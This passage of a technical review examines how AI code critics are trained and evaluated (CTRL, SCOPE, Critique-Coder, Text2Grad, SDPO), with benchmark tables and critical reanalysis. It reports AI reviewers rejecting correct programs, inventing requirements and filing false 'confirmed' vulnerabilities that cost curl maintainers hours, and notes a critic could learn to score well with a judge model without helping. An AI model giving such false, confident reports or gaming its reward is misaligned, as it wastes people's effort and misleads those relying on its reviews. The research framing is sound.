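
A scalar reward model can also give the correct program a low score, but that score doesn't suggest a particular edit or give a reader a false belief about the code. However, a false claim in a critique is specific enough to check, which a low score is not. Running the original program on [0, 2, 2] would immediately refute this claim.

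A critique is harder to check when its claims require specialist knowledge. McAleese and colleagues print CriticGPT's comments on a short encryption program and note that at least one describes a bug that does not exist, but they do not say which. A rater who does not know the encryption library would have to investigate each comment. *ConceptRM* (2026) describes the same problem in code review, where inexperienced developers may accept a confident but false comment and experienced ones spend a lot of effort disproving it.

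### False alarms in recent code review

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models from 2024 and 2025 a task and a program, and asked whether the program met the requirements. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no. The table shows the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval:

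| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, 24B | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 |

Asking for a fix made every model reject more correct programs than asking for a verdict alone, though the size of the effect varied widely. GPT-4o also stopped accepting buggy programs, but it had accepted only 2.4% of them to begin with. Across all the benchmarks, nearly half of the explanations for false rejections cited a supposed fault in the algorithm, often without an input that would show it. Another 14% cited a requirement that didn't exist.

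These prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the written analysis could not influence the verdict. Xie and colleagues' critic and Cao and He's critic write the analysis first, so the result may not apply to them. Rejection rates were even higher on MBPP, where GPT-4o's reached 87.9%, but some of those rejections may be fair readings of vague tasks. Chen and colleagues had added a test to each MBPP description because the wording was sometimes ambiguous.

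Stronger models still raise false alarms in real projects. Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a post on curl creator Daniel Stenberg's blog, reports that the project's security team spent hours on the list, confirmed one vulnerability and found that three others were false positives. Five reports are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that maintainers lose time checking false alarms. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that curl had already stopped offering rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

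Using more critics does not reliably solve the problem. Agarwal had AI agents look for faults in widely used software and assigned other agents to refute their findings. In OpenSSL, an encryption library, all ten reviewing agents endorsed a supposed flaw that would let an attacker learn about encrypted messages by altering them and comparing the library's responses. Another agent compiled the library and ran three test cases, which showed that the responses the attacker would need to tell apart were identical. The reviewers had all relied on the same false assumption. Agents also unanimously rejected a finding in another library that turned out to be a real vulnerability.

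Some developers filter comments before anyone reads them. *HalluJudge* (2026) presents a system that checks whether a comment is grounded in the code under review. On projects from the software company Atlassian, the system achieved an F1 score of 0.85, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of ungrounded comments it catches. Its assessments matched developers' preferences about real comments only 67% of the time, which suggests that developers can dislike a comment even when it is grounded in the code.

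OpenAI moved in a similar direction after CriticGPT. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe a code reviewer that can search the whole repository and run code. Giving GPT-5 these abilities made it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. They also chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that developers will stop using a noisy reviewer. They express the value of a comment as

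```
P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

If a correct bug report saves 30 minutes, checking any report takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5, a report is worth making when it has at least a 43% chance of being right. For a minor problem that would save only 12 minutes, the threshold is 88%.

Within OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That figure is only a rough guide to accuracy, since an author may act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from the automated checks that provide rewards when OpenAI trains models to write code than they do from the reviewer, because they want those checks to catch more mistakes. A false alarm in training can still penalise a correct program, but no developer has to investigate it.

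## CTRL and SCOPE: critics rewarded when their advice repairs the program

When a task comes with tests, developers can judge a critique by whether the coder's revised program passes them, without the human ratings that CriticGPT relied on. Xie and colleagues trained the critic from the odd-index example this way and called the method CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning).

### How CTRL trains its critic

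The critic and the coder both start as the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, and training changes only the critic's weights. The training problems come from TACO, a collection drawn from programming contest and practice sites. Xie and colleagues cut it from 26,443 problems to 18,820 by removing duplicates, malformed problems and 47 that overlapped with their benchmarks.

An untrained critic rarely writes advice that leads to a working program, so the first stage gives it extra information. The coder writes a draft for each problem, a sandbox runs the draft on the tests, and a template turns the result into a hint:

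| What the draft did | Hint given to the critic |
|---|---|
| Passed every test | The draft is correct, so keep the feedback short and positive |
| Failed every test | The draft is entirely wrong, so ask for a fresh start |
| Passed some tests | The input, expected output and actual output of a failed test |
| Crashed | The code and the error it raised |

The critic then writes a critique that should not mention the hint, and the researchers discard any that does. They train the critic to write the remaining critiques from the problem and draft alone. This supervised stage teaches the critic the format and improves its verdicts, but it doesn't check whether the coder can use the advice.

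In the second stage, the critic writes eight critiques of each draft, and the coder writes one revision in response to each critique. A critique gets a reward of 1 if its revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. GRPO turns the eight rewards into advantages, as it does when the outputs are programs.

The same reward trains the critic to leave working code alone. Suppose the draft is already correct, seven of the eight critiques keep it working, and one leads the coder to break it. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the harmful critique gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38.

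The reward is noisy, because the coder may misapply good advice or write a correct program despite bad advice. It is also a single number for the whole critique, so a sentence that describes the real bug gets the same advantage as one that describes a nonexistent bug. Training a critic this way therefore has the same credit assignment problem as training a coder on test results.

### When repeated revision helps

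Xie and colleagues' two-rate model, which combines the share of correct programs kept with the share of wrong ones repaired, shows what such a critic has to achieve. Starting from 10% correct, the two critics in their simulation give:

| Critic | Correct programs kept | Wrong programs repaired | After one round | After two | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 30% | 36% | 51.6% | 75% |
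| Weak | 70% | 15% | 20.5% | 26.3% | 33.3% |

The long-run share of correct programs is the repair rate divided by the sum of the repair and breakage rates, so it doesn't depend on the starting share. With the weak critic, a coder that began with 50% of its programs correct would fall towards 33%. A critic can therefore help on hard problems and do harm on easy ones, where most drafts are already correct.

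### Results on CodeContests

The table gives results on CodeContests with Qwen2.5-Coder as the coder. "Repaired" and "broken" are percentages of all problems, so the initial pass rate plus "repaired" minus "broken" should equal the final pass rate. For one round of CTRL, 7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76.

| Feedback to the coder | Repaired | Broken | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.88 |
| Raw test output | 2.42 | 1.33 | 8.97 |
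| Untrained critic (self-critique) | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Untrained critic that sees the test output | 3.88 | 0.00 | 11.76 |
| Critic after the supervised stage | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| CTRL critic, one round | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |
| CTRL critic, three rounds | 8.12 | 0.85 | 15.15 |
| CTRL critic, five rounds | 9.21 | 0.85 | 16.24 |

The percentages are consistent with five attempts at each of 165 problems, so one round of CTRL solves six or seven more problems each time the full set is attempted.

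An untrained critic that could read the test output did exactly as well as the CTRL critic, which could not. Training therefore helped about as much as access to the tests, and a developer who has tests could get the same result by prompting an untrained critic. The raw test output helped much less when the coder had to interpret it without a critic. Almost half of that difference comes from correct programs that the coder broke. If the feedback came from the same tests as the final grade, a rule against revising passing programs would have prevented this.

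In one measured round, the CTRL critic keeps 89% of correct drafts, close to the simulated strong critic's 90%, but it repairs only 5.1% of wrong ones, compared with 30% in the simulation. With the measured rates, the model predicts a pass@1 of 15.0% after two rounds, 17.8% after three and 22.0% after five. The actual figures were 14.18%, 15.15% and 16.24%. The model assumes that every wrong program has the same chance of repair in every round, while in practice the easy repairs probably come first. Five rounds still slightly more than doubled the coder's pass@1.

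### Whether the advice adds anything to the verdict

The critic from the supervised stage and the final critic appear to judge programs about equally well, with macro F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for passing and failing programs) of 68.55 and 69.10. Yet the final critic's feedback raises pass@1 by 3.4 points more. If the verdicts are equally good, the extra points must come from the advice, which a score alone would not contain.

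Reinforcement learning raised the share of programs that revision repaired by 1.21 points and lowered the share that it broke by 2.18 points, so nearly two thirds of the gain came from correct programs that stayed correct. More accurate verdicts could produce that part of the gain without any advice, because the loop stops when the critic judges a draft correct.

Macro F1 can hide such a change. Xie and colleagues also give separate F1 scores for the two classes: 95.54 and 41.26 for the supervised critic, and 93.19 and 45.02 for the final one. They label the higher score in each pair as the one for passing programs. That can't be right if only about 8% of the drafts pass, so the labels are probably swapped. With the labels reversed, one can work out roughly how often each critic was right:

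| | Supervised critic | CTRL critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts judged correct | 37% | 63% |
| Wrong drafts judged incorrect | 96% | 90% |

So the verdicts did change. The final critic approves many more drafts, including more wrong ones, and this protects correct programs from unnecessary revision.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how much the new verdicts contributed. With the supervised critic, the coder broke about 61% of the correct drafts that the critic rejected and repaired about 4.0% of the wrong ones. If only the verdicts had changed and those rates had not, pass@1 would have risen from 8.36% to about 9.4%. The remaining 2.4 points would then come from better advice. With the new critic, the coder broke only 29% of the rejected correct drafts, down from 61%, and repaired 5.7% of the rejected wrong ones, up from 4.0%.

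This estimate assumes that the coder revises only rejected drafts and that the two critics reject drafts of similar difficulty. It supports the claim that the advice matters, though the advice would account for less than the full 3.4 points. A direct test would give the coder the final critic's verdicts without its explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

### Easier benchmarks and other coders

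The gains were smaller on easier problems. This table gives pass@1 with Qwen2.5-Coder as the coder:

| Critic | Rounds | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.88 | 30.54 | 77.83 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 10.67 | 32.32 | 77.46 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 12.48 | 32.86 | 74.60 |
| CTRL | 1 | 11.76 | 33.21 | 78.84 |
| CTRL | 5 | 16.24 | 33.39 | 78.68 |

The GPT-4o results on MBPP+ illustrate the two-rate model. In one round, GPT-4o's critiques led to repairs on 3.81% of problems and breakages on 4.18%. Those rates imply a long-run share of correct programs of about 76%, which is below the coder's starting point, and pass@1 had fallen by three points after five rounds. On both CodeContests and MBPP+, GPT-4o's critiques led to slightly more repairs than CTRL's, and CTRL scored higher after one round only because its critiques led to fewer breakages.

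CTRL's revisions were also slower to run. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of them exceeded the time limit, compared with 10.54% of the first drafts and 8.93% of revisions guided by GPT-4o. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because the critic leads to more comprehensive programs. Another possibility is that it sometimes recommends brute force, as it did when it proposed nested loops for the substring problem. CTRL also led to larger rewrites than self-critique, with an average similarity between draft and revision of 0.313 compared with 0.482, where 1 means identical code.

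CTRL's critic also helped a stronger coder, GPT-4o, on CodeContests. GPT-4o's pass@1 was 20.61% without feedback, 20.97% with its own critiques and 23.03% with CTRL's. Five rounds with CTRL raised it to 25.45%, while five rounds with the untrained Qwen critic lowered it to 19.52%. CTRL did worse than the untrained critic on LiveCodeBench, where one round with the untrained critic brought GPT-4o to 35.36% and CTRL brought it to 33.39%.

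Before any training, Xie and colleagues had paired coders and critics of three sizes, with the critics reading the test output. They conclude that a critic weaker than its coder usually makes the results worse:

| Coder | 7B critic | 14B critic | 32B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −33% | +22% | −11% |
| 14B | −9% | −9% | +9% |
| 32B | 0% | +30% | +50% |

Their table, which reports relative changes in pass@1 on CodeContests, gives only weak support for that conclusion. Of the three pairs in which the critic was smaller than the coder, one got worse, one stayed the same and one improved by 30%. The changes are exact multiples of one ninth, one eleventh and one tenth, which suggests that each coder solved only about ten problems. A 9% fall could then mean that the coder solved one fewer problem.

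### Revising a program or sampling another

Five rounds of revision can require six programs and five critiques, each with the same token limit. With a similar amount of generated text, one could instead generate 11 programs and use a scalar reward model to select one. Xie and colleagues compared revision with best-of-N only in a simulation.

In that simulation, 10% of independently sampled programs are correct. The better of two classifiers accepts 70% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, so an accepted program is correct 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18) = 28% of the time. Revision can raise that figure because each round increases the share of correct programs, whereas drawing more samples cannot. The strong critic paired with the worse classifier beats best-of-N with the better classifier.

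Two of the assumptions favour revision. One is that the strong critic repairs wrong programs at six times the rate CTRL achieved on CodeContests. The other is that the classifier only accepts or rejects programs. A scalar reward model ranks them, so a larger sample can produce a better top choice, as it did for AceCodeRM. Without a measured comparison at equal compute, CTRL's results don't show that revision is a better use of computation than sampling.

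The critic can also score answers. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of paired answers to coding, mathematics and general questions, it wrote several critiques of each answer and preferred the answer with more "Correct" verdicts. It chose the better answer 64.3% of the time, which Xie and colleagues describe as competitive with stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### SCOPE: points for form and content as well as repair

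In *SCOPE*, Zhang and colleagues build their critic from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The model splits a theorem into subgoals, and SCOPE does the same with programs, though it never runs Lean and proves nothing about the code. Its critic writes three fields in ordinary language: subgoals the program must meet, a gap analysis of where the draft falls short, and a checklist of edge cases. On the digit-counting task, the critic identified the missing check on the first digit.

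The critic first learned from 528 examples based on early releases of LiveCodeBench, with critiques written by DeepSeek-V3. GRPO training followed, with this reward for each critique:

```
reward = w_dense × (λ_emb × similarity + λ_qual × quality)
       + w_sparse × (S(revision) − S(draft))
```

Similarity measures how close the critique is in meaning to DeepSeek-V3's. Quality is GPT-5.2's rating of whether the critique is concise, grounded in the draft and useful for repair. S is an execution score that gives credit for passing some tests and deducts a little for crashes. The other symbols are weights.

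Subtracting the draft's score, which is meant to reward only improvement, has no effect in GRPO. All the critiques in a group concern the same draft, so the subtraction lowers every reward equally, and the group average cancels it. SCOPE's reward differs from CTRL's in its partial credit and its dense term (the part multiplied by w_dense). Both additions can give critiques different rewards when no revision passes every test, a case in which CTRL's reward provides no training signal. The dense term also brings back the risk of over-optimisation, because a critic could learn to score well with GPT-5.2 without helping the coder.

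Zhang and colleagues argue that training becomes unstable without the dense term, and that without the execution score the critic may write plausible advice that doesn't fix the program. They report no results with either term removed.

### SCOPE's results and baselines

Two of the baselines are well-known methods from 2023. In Self-Refine, a language model criticises and then revises its own output. In Reflexion, a model writes reflections on a failed attempt and keeps them for the next one. Zhang and colleagues adapted both by using Qwen3-8B to write the feedback and Qwen3-Coder-30B to write the programs. Their version of Reflexion receives failing inputs, expected outputs and error messages, while Self-Refine and SCOPE receive only the task and the draft.

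The table gives the number of problems solved, with the percentage in brackets. LiveCodeBench v6 has 175 problems here, and the hard part of BigCodeBench, a second set of Python tasks, has 148.

| Method | LiveCodeBench v6 | BigCodeBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 36 (20.6%) | 51 (34.5%) |
| Self-Refine | 58 (33.1%) | – |
| Reflexion | 64 (36.6%) | 54 (36.5%) |
| SCOPE, untrained critic | 64 (36.6%) | – |
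| SCOPE, supervised stage only | 62 (35.4%) | 62 (41.9%) |
| SCOPE, full training | 69 (39.4%) | 63 (42.6%) |

Most of the improvement on LiveCodeBench came before any training. The untrained prover model already matched Reflexion, even though Reflexion had access to test results. Supervised training reduced the number of problems solved by two, and reinforcement learning then raised it by seven. On BigCodeBench, reinforcement learning raised it by only one. BigCodeBench is the cleaner test, because the critic's training problems came from earlier versions of LiveCodeBench.

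Having a second attempt may explain much of the gap between the coder alone and the feedback methods. On LiveCodeBench's array problems, the coder alone solved none, while every feedback method, including Self-Refine, solved 45.5%. Such different critics would be unlikely to reach the same figure if the content of their advice made the difference.

SCOPE's lead over Reflexion is small. On BigCodeBench, SCOPE solved 16 problems that Reflexion missed, and Reflexion solved 7 that SCOPE missed. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time. SCOPE's critic also differs from Reflexion's in base model, training and feedback format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them.

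Zhang and colleagues also found that, on BigCodeBench problems the coder alone had failed, SCOPE's successful revisions changed a median of 28 lines, compared with 35 for Reflexion's. They see this as evidence that explicit subgoals lead to more precise edits. But CTRL improved its results while making larger changes than its baseline, so edit size is not a reliable sign of good advice.

### Critique-Coder: a reward for the verdict alone

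*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) rewards critiques only for their verdicts. It trains a single model both to write programs and to judge them. For 80% of the training problems, the model writes a program and its reward is the share of tests passed. For the other 20%, it reads a program by another model and writes a critique that ends with a verdict of True or False. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise.

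Ruan and colleagues label a program True if it passes more than 80% of its tests, so that a few timeouts don't disqualify a good program. Some wrong programs will therefore be labeled True, and a critique that finds the bug in one of them would get no reward.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with several mixtures of the two kinds of problem:

| Share of problems that ask for a verdict | Average over all benchmarks | LiveCodeBench v5 |
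|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 44.8 | 54.2 |
| 0% (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 45.7 | 56.6 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 59.0 |
| 50% | 46.2 | 56.0 |
| 100% | 44.5 | 56.6 |

The model wrote better programs when practice at judging programs made up a fifth of its training. When it trained only on judging, its average score fell slightly below the untrained model's, although its LiveCodeBench score still rose. Ruan and colleagues used LiveCodeBench v5 to choose which checkpoint to keep, so the scores on that benchmark are probably a little too high. Across the other benchmarks, the 20% mixture scored about 1.2 points higher than ordinary reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter model gained similarly, with an average of 51.5 against 49.8.

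Using the verdicts to choose between programs did not improve the results. The researchers had the 4B model write ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, criticise each one 64 times, and submit the program with the most True verdicts. They conclude that the benefit comes from more careful reasoning before the model answers, not from an ability to check finished programs. They did not test whether another coder could use the critiques as advice.

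### One critique under three rewards

Suppose a draft passes two of five tests. A critique correctly calls it wrong, and the coder's revision passes four. CTRL's reward is 0 because one test still fails. SCOPE's execution term is about 0.4 if S is the share of tests passed, and the critique gets further points for its form and content. Critique-Coder's reward is 1 because the verdict is right. A critique that said only "Incorrect" would still get 1 from Critique-Coder, but CTRL would reward it only if the coder then fixed the program.

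All three methods train the critic with one scalar reward per critique, and the coder uses the critique's text when it revises its program. CTRL and SCOPE therefore use written feedback to help a fixed coder, and their results don't show whether text is a better signal than a number for updating a model's weights.

*Critique-RL* (Xi et al., 2025) rewards the critic first for correct verdicts and then for successful revisions, with a constraint that preserves its ability to judge. The paper reports gains for Qwen2.5-7B of 9.02% on tasks like those in training and 5.70% on others.

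CriticGPT's training rewarded critiques that readers preferred. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) compared that approach with rewarding critiques that led to better revisions. Each critique guided five revisions, and a judge model compared every revision with the original answer twice, swapping their order to reduce bias. The critique's reward was the share of comparisons that the revisions won, with ties counting as half. For comparison, a second critic learned from the same judge's preferences between critiques.

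Five Llama coders averaged 35.84% on MBPP with their first answers. With critics built on Llama-2-7B, their revisions averaged 36.16% before critic training, 36.44% after training on preferred critiques and 39.72% after training on better revisions. With critics built on Llama-3-8B, the corresponding averages were 39.32%, 39.04% and 41.08%.

Yu and colleagues then had people compare critiques and revisions for 200 answers across five kinds of task, including code. The table shows how often raters preferred the revision-trained Llama-3-8B critic, minus how often they preferred its rival, in percentage points:

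| Rival critic | Lead on critiques | Lead on revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 31.0 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on preferred critiques | 8.5 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3-70B, untrained | 50.5 | 19.5 |

People liked the critiques from the preference-trained critic far more than those from the 70B model, but both led to about equally good revisions. When a critic is meant to help a coder, human approval of its critiques is therefore a poor substitute for checking the revised program.

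## Text2Grad and SDPO: written feedback turned into token-level training

CTRL and SCOPE help a coder only while their critics are running. To improve the coder's first drafts, developers have to use the feedback in training, which requires turning it into numbers. In *Text2Grad* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues get those numbers from a model that marks the parts of a program that a critique praises or faults. Hübotter and colleagues get them by measuring how an error message changes the coder's predictions, a method they call SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization). In both cases, the trained coder works without feedback.

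### How Text2Grad marks a program

Text2Grad begins with examples from GPT-4o. For each task and program, GPT-4o reasons about the program's quality, writes a critique, and quotes the good and poor spans exactly. For program B from the digit-counting task, which used `product` where it needed `permutations`, GPT-4o might write that the program reuses digits, then quote `product` as a poor span and the check on the first digit as a good one. Every token in a good span gets a reward of +1, every token in a poor span gets −1, and the rest get 0.

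Llama-3.1-8B then learns from about 10,000 code examples to write the critique and the list of spans itself. About 84% of the tokens this reward model marked as poor were also poor in GPT-4o's labels, and it found 71% of the tokens GPT-4o had marked as poor. Human annotators agreed with the code annotations 94% of the time.

In the last stage, PPO trains the coder on these rewards. Wang and colleagues define the basic update as

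```
Σ_t  δ_t · ∇ log π(token t | task, earlier tokens)
```

where δ_t is the reward for token t and the gradient points in the direction that makes the token more likely. PPO replaces δ_t with an advantage that also counts later rewards, discounted by a factor for each token of distance. Suppose `product` gets −1, five tokens of the correct check get +1 each, the check starts ten tokens later, and the factor is 0.95. The later rewards add 2.71, so `product` ends up with +1.71 even though it is the bug. PPO's value network has to correct for this by predicting the later rewards and subtracting them.

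The paper also argues that token-level rewards are nearly three times as effective for early credit assignment. That figure is the ratio of the discount weight on a reward given 20 tokens before the end to the weight on the same reward given at the end. It does not measure learning, and the ratio would be 1 with a discount factor of 1.

Marking spans loses part of the critique. A penalty on `product` makes that word less likely, but the update doesn't favour `permutations` over other replacements. Missing code is even harder to mark. Program A has no check on the first digit, so it contains no faulty tokens, and the annotator would have to mark correct code nearby.

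The paper's case study has this difficulty. The task is to decide whether two strings of brackets can be joined, in either order, so that every bracket has a partner. The critique explained that the program never checked the two joined strings, but the reward model marked the loop over the first string as the poor span. Wang and colleagues write that a single update then rewrites only the highlighted lines, but an update changes weights that the coder uses for every line of every program, so its effects can't be confined to those lines.

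### Text2Grad against a scalar reward

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on problems from KodCode and tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, including the stricter "plus" versions. The baselines include PPO with a scalar reward, PPO with a score for each step, and ILF, the method that trains on repaired programs. The figures are pass@1 in per cent:

| Training | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ | Average |
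|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 58.5 | 66.7 | 55.0 | 61.1 |
| PPO, scalar reward | 64.6 | 61.0 | 68.5 | 55.8 | 62.5 |
| PPO, scores for steps | 61.5 | 59.8 | 65.1 | 54.9 | 60.3 |
| ILF | 63.4 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 57.1 | 62.3 |
| Text2Grad without critiques | 63.8 | 57.3 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 59.2 |
| Text2Grad | 67.7 | 61.6 | 73.3 | 61.6 | 66.1 |

Text2Grad's average is 3.6 points above PPO's, mostly because of MBPP. The paper's text also reports a 3.6-point lead on HumanEval+, but the table shows 0.6, which is one problem out of 164. With Mistral-7B as the coder, Text2Grad averaged 45.3 and PPO averaged 42.4.

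This experiment compares text-derived rewards with a learned score, which ILF, CTRL and SCOPE did not do. But the scalar baseline appears weak. It improved on the untrained coder by only 1.4 points, and in the CodeScaler experiments, replacing one scalar reward model with another changed results by nine points. The table also has no coder trained on pass/fail results, although KodCode supplies tests for its problems.

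The version without critiques scored below the untrained coder. Its reward model learned from spans that GPT-4o had listed without first reasoning or writing a critique, and its labels were less precise: 75% of the tokens it marked as poor matched, compared with 84% for the version with critiques. The ablation supports the claim that a model marks code more accurately when it writes out its reasoning first. Wang and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that written feedback is essential in addition to the span labels, but the coder never sees the critique, and deleting the text after extracting the spans would not change the update.

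### How SDPO scores each token

SDPO trains the coder on written feedback without a separate critic or span labels. The coder writes a program, and a sandbox runs it and returns feedback such as an error message. The same model then recomputes the probability of each token in its program, this time with the feedback in its prompt. Hübotter and colleagues call the model with the feedback in its prompt the *self-teacher*. Training moves the predictions the coder makes without the feedback towards the self-teacher's, which is called *self-distillation*. This requires one more pass through the network but no newly generated text.

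The paper sets SDPO's advantage beside GRPO's, here without the division by the standard deviation:

```
GRPO:  A = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_K)
SDPO:  A = log [ π(token | task, feedback) / π(token | task) ]
```

Both probabilities in the second line also depend on the program up to that token. Suppose the task is to return the average of a list, or 0 if the list is empty, and the coder writes:

```python
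def average(nums):
    return sum(nums) / len(nums)
```

On an empty list, Python raises a "division by zero" error. If two of eight programs pass their tests, the mean reward is 0.25, and GRPO gives every token of this program −0.25. SDPO's values depend on how the error message changes the model's predictions, for which the table uses invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | GRPO advantage | SDPO advantage |
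|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.25 | −1.10 |
| `if`, in place of `return` | 0.05 | 0.60 | – | +2.48 |
| `sum` | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.25 | 0 |
| `len` | 0.98 | 0.98 | −0.25 | 0 |

SDPO does not adjust `sum` and `len`, and concentrates its training signal on the point where a check for an empty list could go. It also assigns a value to `if`, which the coder did not write, so it can encourage the coder to add a missing line, which Text2Grad's spans cannot do. If all eight programs failed, GRPO's advantages would be zero, but the values SDPO derives from the error message would stay the same.

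The update multiplies each advantage by the coder's probability for that token, so a repair that the coder would almost never write is reinforced only weakly. The method also relies on the model to work out the right repair from the message. If the model wrongly concluded that the function should return `None` for an empty list, SDPO would train it towards that mistake, because the loss contains no term for whether the suggested change passes the tests.

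### Results on LiveCodeBench v6

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest problems released between February and May 2025. After 80 steps, the model's score had risen from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated programs.

The comparison is with an execution reward, not a learned one. Most of the feedback consisted of runtime errors, failed tests and passing programs rather than critiques. When at least one program for a task passed, the self-teacher's prompt included a passing program as a sample solution. According to the paper's description, the prompt included the test output only when none had passed.

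An ablation separates these kinds of feedback. The self-teacher's accuracy comes from having it write new programs before training, and the coder's comes from the first 60 training steps:

| What the self-teacher saw | Self-teacher's accuracy | Trained coder's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test output | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A passing program | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Test output and a passing program | 42.5 | 48.3 |
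| Both, and the failed attempt | 39.3 | 44.5 |

With test output alone, the coder finished slightly below GRPO's 41.2%, although GRPO had 20 more steps. The large gain required programs that passed the tests. The coder had written these itself, and GRPO also learns from such programs. Including test output along with them added 5.7 points. If the output appeared only when every program had failed, those points came from tasks on which GRPO learns nothing. Showing the failed attempt in the prompt made results worse because it led the self-teacher to repeat the same approach.

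SDPO differs from GRPO in the feedback it uses and in giving each token its own advantage. To test these differences separately, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each program and gave every token in it that average. This version still beat GRPO, and full SDPO did better again, so both differences helped.

Results on other tasks also suggest that token-level credit contributes to the gains. On science questions and tool use, where the only outside feedback was a score, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. The self-teacher's context included a successful answer from the same group but no error messages or critiques. However, GRPO scored about three points higher on biology with both models tested.

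SDPO's gain on code depended on model size. It was only slightly better than GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and worse with the older Qwen2.5 at 1.5 billion. Mixing the two methods' advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, helped the 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one. Hübotter and colleagues suggest that small models can't yet work out their mistakes from the feedback.

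They also tested a method similar to ILF, having the initial self-teacher write new programs and training the coder on those that passed. This reached 42.7%, six points less than SDPO, despite requiring twice as many generated programs.

### The same problems in training and evaluation

SDPO's coding experiment trained and evaluated the model on the same 131 problems. Training used half of each problem's tests and evaluation used all of them, so the evaluation included the training tests and did not measure performance on new problems. The paper notes that the trained model beat Claude Sonnet 4's 40.5% on the public leaderboard, but the comparison is not fair because Claude Sonnet 4 had not been trained specifically on those problems.

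In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with half of the problems held out. They trained three models for 200 steps, with four runs of each method. The first two columns of results show the change in accuracy on unseen problems, in percentage points. The last shows SDPO's change on the training problems when scored with tests that it had not trained on:

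| Coder | GRPO, unseen problems | SDPO, unseen problems | SDPO, training problems with new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

SDPO's coders learned to solve the training problems, since their programs also passed most of the new tests. Their skill did not transfer to other problems, whereas part of GRPO's did. They also wrote fewer distinct programs per training problem, which suggests they had memorised particular solutions. Repeatedly imitating a self-teacher that has a passing program in its prompt would naturally lead to this.

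The replication also reproduced the original result. After 80 steps, SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the training problems with all three models. GRPO overtook it on both Qwen3 models after about 160 steps, and at step 200 GRPO led by 46.2% to 44.0% on the new tests with the 8B model. SDPO therefore improved faster at first, but whether it finished with higher accuracy depended on when training stopped.

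The split has only about 65 training problems, which makes it a severe test of generalisation, and a larger set might reduce memorisation. But GRPO improved on unseen problems with the same training set. With SDPO, even the 14B model gained nothing on unseen problems, although the method is supposed to work better with larger models.

Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of each method's updates with the direction that would most increase reward on held-out problems. With Qwen3 models, SDPO's updates matched that direction less well than GRPO's and often pointed away from it. On the science and tool-use tasks, SDPO did about as well as GRPO in the domain it trained on. But in four of five cases, it lowered average accuracy in the other domains by 7 to 17 points. GRPO's average changes outside the training domain ranged from −2.1 to +1.6 points.

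One of SDPO's experiments avoids the issue of shared tasks because each run aims to solve one particular problem. The model attempts the problem, updates its weights from the feedback, and tries again. On nine very hard problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs. Sampling repeatedly from the original model succeeded in 41.5%, and a conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt succeeded in 35.6%.

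The paper's headline figure of three times fewer attempts is for reaching a 22% chance of success on those nine problems. The average number of attempts fell by much less, from 2,180 with repeated sampling to 1,739 with SDPO, if failed runs are counted as 2,750 attempts. SDPO needed more attempts on average than repeated sampling on eight of the 19 hard and very hard problems.

### Other failures of self-distillation

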